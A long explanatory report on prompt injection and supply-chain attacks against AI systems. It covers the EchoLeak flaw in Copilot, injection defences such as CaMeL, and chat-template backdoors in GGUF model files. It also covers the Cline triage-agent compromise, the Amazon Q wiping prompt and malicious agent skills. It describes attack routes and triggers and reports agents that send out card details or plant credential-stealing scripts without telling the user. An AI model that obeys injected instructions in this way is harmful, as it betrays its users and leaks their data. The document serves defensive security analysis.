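Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while NIST scored it 7.5, which counts as high. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows where they differed. They agreed that the attack was easy, with 3.9 points for exploitability, and that it was a serious breach of confidentiality. Microsoft also counted a small effect on the integrity of data, and judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component. This raised the impact from 3.6 points to 4.7 and added a multiplier of 1.08:

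$$\text{NIST: } 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5 \qquad\qquad \text{Microsoft: } 1.08 \times (4.7 + 3.9) \approx 9.3$$

Microsoft's score seems to fit better, because the sender of an email could obtain files from other systems without having the right to read them.

There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. These statements probably aren't independent, because Microsoft ran the service and was in the best position to look for signs of an attack.

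The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told her that this was very long for such a flaw, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft completed the fix in May on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything.

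It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page from the same team, mentions that companies could configure Copilot to ignore outside email. If that setting worked as described, it should have stopped the attack, but Copilot's answers would also have left out emails from the companies' own customers and suppliers.

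According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since made Copilot strip the unusual links and embedded pictures from incoming outside content. This blocks one way of leaking data but doesn't stop the model from treating an email's text as instructions. In 2026 Microsoft announced in *CVE-2026-42824* that it had fixed another command-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

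### Why an intact model served the sender

Copilot's model followed instructions in its input, which is roughly what its developers had trained it to do. Nobody had poisoned its training data or altered the model file.

Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for the employee's question and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for the retrieved passages. The application joins them into one sequence, and the model computes

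$$P(\text{next token} \mid s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, r_1 \,\Vert\, \cdots \,\Vert\, r_k),$$

where $\Vert$ means "followed by". Suppose $r_3$ is the stranger's email. Nothing in the formula records who wrote it, and any labels that the application puts around it are just more tokens.

When an adversarial image makes a classifier label an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, the label is wrong no matter who asked for it, and a perfect classifier would have resisted the attack. Copilot's response to the injected email, by contrast, could have been entirely correct if the employee had written the instructions, since an employee may well want an assistant to find the most sensitive item in a set of documents and put it in a particular format. Copilot's mistake was doing this for a stranger, and a model that follows instructions better could also be more useful to the stranger. Ravia notes that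 the ability of GPT-4, the model behind Copilot, to follow complicated instructions helped the attack.

Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of this problem in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can control someone else's assistant by planting text where the assistant will retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat with web pages containing hidden instructions. In most earlier examples of prompt injection, the user typed the malicious text.

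### Where the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025), David C argues that comparing the two attacks encourages people to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction inside it. Detecting injections, labelling the data and training the model to prefer real instructions are all attempts to add one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

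He recommends that developers assume an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The boiler company's assistant could then summarise a stranger's email, but it couldn't look up customer records while the email was in its input. This would be safe but inconvenient, since answering a customer's email often requires that customer's record.

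In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) also object to the comparison, but they argue that SQL injection mostly harms a database, while prompt injection can let an attacker do anything the application has permission to do. This contrast is weaker than the NCSC's because, as David C points out, SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server.

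The comparison still helps explain the cause of the problem. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears that companies adding language models to everything will lead to another decade of them.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Some remedies train models not to obey the wrong person. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages.

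The training examples teach the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it weren't there if it conflicts with them. For EchoLeak, the right answer would be whatever Copilot would have said if the email had contained no instructions.

Wallace and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model became more resistant even to kinds of attack they had left out of its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

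The approach is attractive because the application keeps all its features. Brodt and colleagues rate it as placing no burden on users and needing little maintenance, although the developer has to retrain the model. But it makes a successful injection less likely, not impossible. Deciding what the model should ignore is also hard, because people often want an assistant to act on a document. If an employee asks it to follow the steps in a supplier's email, the steps are both data and instructions.

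Published tests can also make training look more reliable than it is. Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to break injection defences, some of which relied on training.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In the other group of remedies, developers assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and design the application to limit the damage. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

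Suppose an employee of the boiler company asks an assistant built this way to send a customer the manual he requested in his last email. The assistant works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program. The program finds the customer's last email, extracts the name of the manual, fetches that file and sends it to the customer.
2. A separate model reads the email and extracts the name. It has no tools, so injected instructions can't make it send or delete anything.
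3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks that record against the company's rules. It might refuse to send a file to an address that came from an untrusted email, or ask the employee first.

The planning model never receives the email, so the email can't add a step to the plan. It can still supply a false value. An attacker might make the second model return a confidential file's name instead of a manual's, and the plan would fetch and send that file. The record of sources and permissions is meant to catch this. Simpler designs that fix the plan but don't track values lack this protection.

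Debenedetti and colleagues measured the drawbacks using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks that some of the same researchers had published in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, in which an attacker's text appears in something the agent reads. The agent needs to complete the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system. Its design makes some tasks difficult, such as carrying out a to-do list on a web page, because the planner would need to read the page before writing the plan.

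Other defences reduce usefulness in other ways. In the original AgentDojo study, a detector that scanned tool results for injections cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but its false alarms also stopped many legitimate tasks. Another defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text and withheld the rest, which cut the rate to 7.5%. It can't stop an attack that needs the same tools as the user's task, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

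CaMeL's guarantee extends to attacks the testers didn't try, but it covers only what the rules cover. Somebody has to write those rules, and employees who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. The design also doesn't prevent an injected email from making a summary false. EchoLeak is an awkward case for CaMeL because Copilot's harmful output was just text in an answer, which became an action when the browser loaded the picture. CaMeL would probably have stopped the leak only if its rules had treated displaying an outside picture as sending data.

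CaMeL protects an application roughly as a parameterised query protects a database, by fixing the commands before the untrusted data arrives. This doesn't contradict David C, who cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on mitigating injection through design. The model that reads the email is as easy to confuse as before, but it can't choose any actions. For an assistant with access to private data, this is a better basis for security than training alone. Training is still useful alongside it for tasks that a fixed plan can't handle.

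### Injection resistance in 2026

Developers now publish figures for prompt injection and jailbreaks separately. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen while attackers planted instructions in the content on that screen. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. When attackers had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

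Some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but in about a fifth of the scenarios none did, even without the safeguards. The setting also matters a great deal, since none of the attacks on the same model succeeded in a test of coding tasks.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, which these numbers don't apply to. But the figures for 200 attempts are the relevant ones, because strangers can send a company as many emails as they like. A safeguard that lowers the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1% is worth having, but it isn't enough on its own to protect the company's files.

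### From one injection to a chain of steps

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" now covers only the beginning of many attacks. They propose the word "promptware" for malicious prompts that work like malware, and describe a "kill chain" of seven stages that such an attack may go through. The term "kill chain" comes from older models of computer intrusions, in which a defender can stop an attack by blocking any necessary stage.

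| Stage | What happens | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | Copilot retrieves the email |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that training or instructions should prevent | Copilot automatically combines the email with private data |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out what data and tools it has | None |
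| Persistence | The text remains available for later sessions | The email stays in the mailbox |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised assistant | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | None |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Data leaves the company |

They examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and report that at least 21 crossed four or more stages and none crossed more than five. Their breakdown by period puts the number that crossed at least four at 22, with none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026.

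Some of the longer attacks could spread without further action by the attacker. Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious prompt into outgoing messages, which could then infect other people's assistants. In another demonstration that year, researchers planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it keep fetching new commands from a web page. Only two of the 36 cases included this kind of remote control through prompts alone.

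The trend is real in the sample, but the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers. It may reflect more ambitious researchers and assistants with more tools, and it doesn't show how often criminals carry out such attacks. Some of the classifications are also generous. Brodt and colleagues describe privilege escalation as jailbreaking, yet in EchoLeak they apply the term to the automatic mixing of outside email with internal data, which Copilot was designed to do. Without that stage, EchoLeak would have three stages instead of four.

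The stages are more useful as a list of places to stop an attack. If an injected email gets past the classifier, the application can still refuse to save its text in long-term memory, require approval for an outgoing message or block an unfamiliar address. Brodt and colleagues also describe ways around individual defences. For example, an attacker can evade a fixed plan by planting an instruction that takes effect later, when the user says something as ordinary as "thanks". A company therefore needs controls at several stages, especially where data can leave.

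### The five questions for EchoLeak

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Anyone who can send an employee an email |
| What can they change? | The text of the email, but not the model, the employee's question or the company's own documents |
| At what stage? | Use; the email waits in the mailbox until a question causes Copilot to retrieve it |
| Who is harmed? | The company, and anyone whose private information is in the model's input |
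| Where can a defence act? | In the model's training, in what the application retrieves and lets the model do, and in where the browser may send data; Microsoft controls most of these, while the company can mainly restrict what Copilot reads |

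## A chat template that hides instructions inside a model file

Injected instructions can arrive in an email, as in EchoLeak, or inside a model file, hidden in the chat template. The attacker alters the template of an ordinary language model and republishes the file. Whenever a user's message contains a phrase the attacker chose, the template adds the attacker's instructions to the model's input. This supply-chain attack delivers a prompt injection that, like a backdoor, takes effect only when its trigger appears.

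*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated the attack on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Fogel works for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then tested the attack on 18 models and several agents.

### What a chat template does at each call

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. The chat template turns this list into the single text that the model expects. Most templates are programs written in Jinja2 that can loop over the messages, test conditions and insert text. Features such as tool use require this.

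Suppose an employee of the boiler company asks its assistant a question:

1. The application sends the company's system prompt and the employee's question to the inference engine, the program that runs the model.
2. The engine runs the template, which writes out the system prompt, the question and the markers between them as one text.
3. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens.
4. The model processes the tokens and generates an answer.

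The engine runs the template for every call. Because the template assembles the whole text, it can check the question for a phrase and, if the phrase is there, insert new text ahead of the company's system prompt. Developers train models to give system text the most weight, so the model treats the addition as an instruction from the company. The employee sees the question and the answer, but normally not the assembled text.

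### What the attacker needs

The GGUF format stores the template in the same file as the weights. Model developers usually publish full-size weights and other people make the quantized copies, so a company that downloads a GGUF file often relies on someone other than the developer. Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues.

In this threat model, the attacker downloads a model file, replaces its chat template and uploads the result. He doesn't change the weights, touch the training data or enter the victim's servers. He doesn't have to be present when someone uses the model, because victims type the trigger phrase themselves. He can choose a phrase that his targets are likely to type anyway.

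Write $m$ for the conversation, $m_u$ for the user's latest message, $T$ for the original template and $T'$ for the altered one. The trigger is $\tau$, the hidden instructions are $\pi$, and $\Vert$ again means "followed by". Then

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \,\Vert\, T(m) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In other words, the template puts the attacker's instructions first if the user's message contains the trigger, and otherwise works normally.

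An altered template hides the attack better than BadNets, whose backdoored networks did noticeably worse on clean speed-limit signs. The model gets exactly the same input as before unless the trigger appears, so testing it on other inputs can't reveal the backdoor. But the rule is written in the file as text, so anyone who opens the template can look for the trigger, whereas a trigger learned in training is encoded in billions of weights. The attacker relies mainly on few people looking and on the addition taking up fewer than ten lines of a program that may have hundreds.

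### Wrong answers and planted links

Fogel and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They ran each model with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. Comparing these four combinations shows whether the trigger phrase has an effect on its own.

In the first attack, the hidden instructions told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each combination of template (original or altered) and trigger (present or absent). Accuracy averaged 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. The other two combinations changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One model, for example, gave Sydney as the capital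 of Australia.

The second attack made models include a link chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 80%, which is true only of the first two forms. No model produced the link in any of the other combinations.

The researchers repeated the tests on three models with four inference engines, and the results differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because every engine runs the template in the file.

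Fogel and colleagues argue that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way. The Llama results fit this argument, since the share of answers with the visible link rose from 39% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 100% in the 70-billion-parameter one. But Qwen3-4B included the visible link every time and still answered 68% of the factual questions correctly when told not to. Whether a model follows an instruction seems to depend on the instruction as well as on the model's general ability. The researchers don't claim to have shown that following instructions better causes a model to be easier to exploit.

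### Agents that carry out hidden instructions

A later version of the paper added demonstrations with agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they take actions. In one, an agent bought goods from a mock online shop. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In another, a programming agent built a web application and added a script from an outside address without telling the developer. The script stole login data from a person who opened the application. Neither agent did anything unusual without the trigger, though there were only three such trials for the first agent and five for the second.

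The researchers also ran three models on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and counted 3,868 runs in total. Agent Security Bench tests whether an agent will use a tool that an attacker has added.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
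| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

These are attack success rates with the altered template. On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. GPT-OSS-20B often chose the attacker's tool on Agent Security Bench even with the original template, so only about half of its 33.5% is due to the backdoor.

Fogel and colleagues doubt that Qwen3-8B is safer than the other two models, though it appears to be. In 46% of the AgentDojo attacks that failed against it, the model concentrated on the user's task and passed over the hidden instructions. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the other two models received ready-made details for the harmful action and Qwen3-8B did not. The researchers expect that the same details would close much of the gap, but they haven't tested this.

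The abstract's claim that the attack got past every injection defence tested is too strong. Adding warning instructions to the prompt cut the success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, so text elsewhere in the prompt can weaken the effect of the hidden instructions. But this defence was useless in practice, because the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. The other three defences made little difference to Mistral-8B.

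All four defences work through the prompt. Fogel and colleagues did not test a design like CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. An altered template would also insert the attacker's instructions into that model's prompt, so the plan could be malicious. CaMeL would still enforce its rules about where data may go, which might have stopped the theft of the card details.

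### Four attacks compared by access

The paper compares the attack with three others to show what is new about it. System-prompt injection here means that an attacker changes a company's standing instructions on the company's own servers.

| | Training-time poisoning | System-prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Altered template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs access to training | Yes | No | No | No |
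| Needs control of the victim's deployment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Needs access while the model is in use | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes the weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Remains after the model restarts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Input filters can reach the instructions | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Costs the attacker little | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

An attacker using an altered template needs none of the three kinds of access, but does need a victim to download the file, a requirement the table omits.

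The contrast with poisoning is also small, because a republisher can fine-tune a downloaded model on his own computer and upload the result without access to the developer's training process. Souly and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that switches off refusals. An attacker who alters the template instead saves time and computing power, leaves the weights clean and doesn't risk making the model worse at other things.

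The comparison omits indirect prompt injection. The sender in EchoLeak also needed no access to training or to the company's servers, and nobody had to download anything. But the sender had to get an email past a classifier and hope that Copilot would retrieve it, while an altered template runs every time.

### Why the usual tools miss it

A weight scan searches for traces that training left in the model's numbers. Here there are none, because the attacker changed only the template.

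File scanners look for code that could harm the computer. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scans include tools from JFrog and another security company, Protect AI. The scans raised no warning, which the paper documents with a screenshot for one of the models. The researchers then removed the models.

Templates had caused a security problem before, but it was the kind these scanners are built to detect. In 2024, Patrick Peng reported that a malicious template could run arbitrary code on a computer that loaded the model with the llama-cpp-python library. The library's developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox, which restricts what they can do. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, a page about threats in GGUF files, also warns about templates that run outside a sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't stop this attack, because the template only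 has to write text for the model, which a sandbox must allow.

Prompt filters usually check the user's message before it reaches the inference engine. The message contains only an ordinary phrase at that point, because the template adds the attacker's instructions later, inside the engine. A filter on the model's answers could still block a link to an unknown site, so Fogel overstated the risk in 2025 by claiming that attackers could "bypass all existing security controls" this way. Such a filter would be much less likely to catch a factual error, such as an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital.

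### BadTemplate, a parallel study

Two of the paper's four authors work for Pillar, whose product detects altered templates, and the other two work for the technology company Fujitsu, so it helps that a university group in China studied the same attack separately. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or sorting news by topic. The hidden instructions were to give a particular label to any text that contained the trigger, which worked much like the sticker in BadNets.

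The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, but results for the six open models varied widely. With a single word as the trigger, Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of film reviews but only 35.6% of product reviews. Some of the test texts already belonged to the attacker's category, so even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would show a 50% success rate on a task with two categories. Phi-3.5's 47% on film reviews is therefore no evidence that the attack worked.

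Wang and colleagues report at least 91% for three closed models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They couldn't change those models' templates, so they put the instructions in the system prompt. The result shows that the models would obey such instructions, but an attacker who republishes files can't alter a template that runs on Google's or OpenAI's servers.

The study independently confirms that an altered template can control a model without any training, and that Hugging Face's checks missed it, though it isn't an exact replication because the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 attempts. Newer models might do better, but the test is difficult because an instruction to label a text as sports news doesn't look harmful by itself.

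### What would catch an altered template

The simplest check is to compare the template in the downloaded file with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and prints any lines that differ. The company has to take the template from the downloaded file because, in 2025, a model's Hugging Face page showed only the template from the first GGUF file, so an attacker could put a clean file first and altered ones after it.

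The comparison also flags harmless changes, and Fogel and colleagues think a simple version would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale. People have good reasons to change templates. Fogel and colleagues, for example, wrote a template that marks the user's text as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised the average share of jailbreaks that seven models refused from about 61% to 73%.

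A hub might still be able to review chat templates, because many files share the same one. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories. Reviewers could read each of these once and then read only new ones. The researchers also suggest an automated scanner that looks for templates which check the user's words and then add system instructions. They admit that an attacker who expects such a scanner could disguise this logic.

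A signature on the whole file would also expose the change, provided the company accepts only the developer's signature. A quantized copy made by someone else would fail this check even if it hadn't been tampered with. But quantizing doesn't require changing the template, so if developers signed their templates, as Fogel (2026) recommends in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, a company could check the template even when it can't check the weights.

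### Use by attackers and the platforms' replies

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, who works for the data-analysis software company Splunk, looked for malicious templates in about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. He found none and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". Where a file's template differed from the one in the repository's description, the differences were mostly in style or structure. However, he narrowed the data down to about 50 templates worth inspecting, while Fogel put the number of distinct templates that month at around 2,600. The two may have counted differently, but Hodgkinson's method may still have missed some suspicious templates. His data also predate the November 2026 attack on GGUF users, in which altered templates helped to spread malware.

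*Canary*, an unsigned web page from 2026, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in a scan of 185,000 models, 20 that ran code and four that only changed the model's behaviour. Nobody seems to have verified this, and the one example it names comes from a repository labelled as a test.

Pillar warned Hugging Face and LM Studio about the attack in June 2025. It wrote to Hugging Face on 6 June. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the problem was how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate changes but would consider the matter in future versions. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, loads templates automatically. Its developers answered that users are responsible for choosing models they can trust. Fogel and colleagues reported that neither platform had committed to a fix by the time they wrote their 2026 paper.

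In its answer, LM Studio expects a lot from users who can't see the template in the program and may not know it exists. Hugging Face has a better case, since it can't guarantee that every template is harmless. But it could at least display each file's template so that careful users can check it themselves.

### The five questions for an altered chat template

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Anyone who can publish a model file that other people will download |
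| What can they change? | The chat template, and through it the instructions the model receives; the weights stay the same |
| At what stage? | Distribution; the harm comes during use, when someone's message contains the trigger |
| Who is harmed? | The company that runs the model, its users, and people who use whatever its agents produce |
| Where can a defence act? | At the developer, by signing the template; at the hub, by reviewing and displaying templates; at the company, by comparing the template before loading the model and limiting what agents may do |

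## A prompt injection that led to a compromised software package

Altering a chat template is a supply-chain attack that leads to a prompt injection. A prompt injection in text that an AI agent reads can also lead to a compromised software package. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. The attacker used a publishing credential that was most likely stolen through a prompt injection.

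### What the triage agent could read and do

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent to sort new issues, which are bug reports and requests posted on the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone with a GitHub account can post one. Each new issue started a workflow (an automated job on GitHub's servers) in which Anthropic's model Claude read the issue and responded to it. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and that Claude could run shell commands, edit files and search the web.

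In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) writes that the workflow could read the project's code but not change it. The only secret it could reach directly was its key for accessing Claude.

However, all of the project's workflows shared a cache, which stores files from earlier runs to save time. One of these workflows built and published a trial version of Cline every night, so it held the publishing credentials. An attacker could get from an issue to those credentials in four steps:

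1. The attacker posts an issue whose title contains instructions, and Claude follows them by running a command that starts the attacker's code.
2. The code puts altered files in the shared cache.
3. The nightly workflow loads the altered files and runs them.
4. The attacker's code, now inside the nightly workflow, copies the credentials and sends them out.

The triage workflow couldn't overwrite files in the cache, but GitHub deletes old files when the cache gets too big. An attacker could fill it with junk until GitHub deleted the real files, then put altered ones in their place. This had become much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting files immediately instead of once a day.

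The credentials for publishing Cline's trial version also worked for ordinary releases. Two of the stores that distribute Cline issue credentials per publisher rather than per product. The third, the JavaScript registry npm, can limit a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach someone. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then began replacing the credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. The team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials for npm and another store. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

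At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous version was a script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The unauthorised release didn't affect Cline's extensions for code editors, which most of its users would get from other stores.

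*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. LWN (2026) described these as 4,000 installations, but automated systems also download packages, and the number of people who installed this one is unknown. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The release probably did little harm. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, calls OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run in the background with broad access to the computer. But a researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, pointed out that the script didn't start the background service. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions from before the end of January, but that shouldn't have mattered because the script installed the latest version. Still, the attacker could have used the same token to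 publish a version of Cline that stole passwords.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Khan tested only the first step, in a copy of Cline's repository. The evidence for the other steps comes from traces that someone else left.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title gets Claude to run a stranger's code | It worked in all of Khan's tests on the copy |
| Altered files reach the nightly workflow | Between 31 January and 3 February, the real workflow failed in a way that Khan associates with this kind of tampering |
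| Someone obtains a publishing credential | The anonymous email claimed this, and the release of 17 February confirmed it for npm |
| Someone publishes an unauthorised version | Cline confirmed it |

Nobody has publicly identified an issue that started the real attack. Khan calls the triage agent "the most obvious path" for whoever tampered with the cache, but says the actual route is unclear. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the agent, then says a third party used the token. The Hacker News reports the whole chain as fact, while the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry says someone "reportedly" exploited the injection.

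### A malicious prompt inside Amazon Q

The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 also involved a compromised release, but in that case the payload was a prompt. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant with an open-source extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the project's build system had too much access. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the repository, and the build system automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

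The added code called Amazon's own agent with a prompt telling it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). A syntax error prevented the code from running. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the malicious version's release to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July, six days later.

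Both incidents depended on a credential that gave too much access or stayed valid for too long. A filter for injected text might have stopped the first step of the attack on Cline, but it would not have affected the token in Amazon's build system.

### Skills and tool descriptions as dependencies

Besides the code dependencies familiar to software developers, agents have dependencies made of text. An agent skill is a folder containing a document of instructions and sometimes scripts, and a user installs it by copying it to where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then follows the document and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has. Many skills contain no code. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44% of the skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users,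 but in only 12% to 16% of those from its other sources.

A tool description, which tells the model what a tool does and how to call it, is a similar kind of dependency. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's code usually runs on someone else's server, while a skill's scripts run on the user's computer. But the tool's description still goes into the model's input, so whoever writes it can add instructions. The server's operator may also be able to change the description after the user has connected.

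A malicious package usually runs its code when someone installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is doing a job for the user. This disguises the attack. For example, reading passwords can look like logging in, and collecting files can look like gathering context (*MalSkillBench*, 2026). The harmful part is often ordinary malware. Of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

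Even when the malware is ordinary, the text matters because it can lead the agent to run the malware. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found in a technical report that 91% of the malicious skills they confirmed combined harmful code with prompt injection. They work for Snyk, which makes a scanner for skills.

### How many skills are malicious

Published rates range from a fraction of one percent to almost half, mostly because they count different things.

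| Study | Skills examined | Result | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 from two registries | 157 malicious (0.16%) | Test runs of suspicious skills, then human review |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | 76 malicious (1.9%) | Human review of some of the skills a scanner had flagged |
| Pandey and colleagues, July and August 2026 | 6,309 from two marketplaces | 206 malicious (3.3%) and 132 suspicious (2.1%) | Scores from AI models |
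| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | 2,887 cases that two scanners had already flagged | 15 still suspicious (0.52%) | Comparison with the rest of the project's code |

The first two rates are probably too low, because Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 skills that matched known attack patterns, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. More than half of the 157 malicious skills in the first study came from a single attacker, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

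Pandey and colleagues' rate is harder to interpret. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which a security tester might want. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, they got the same verdict 84% of the time. Both studies covered a marketplace called skillsmp, where Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 (0.19%) and Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 260 of 3,947 (6.6%). The marketplace may have changed in the months between the studies, but the 35-fold difference is probably due more to how each study defined and detected a threat.

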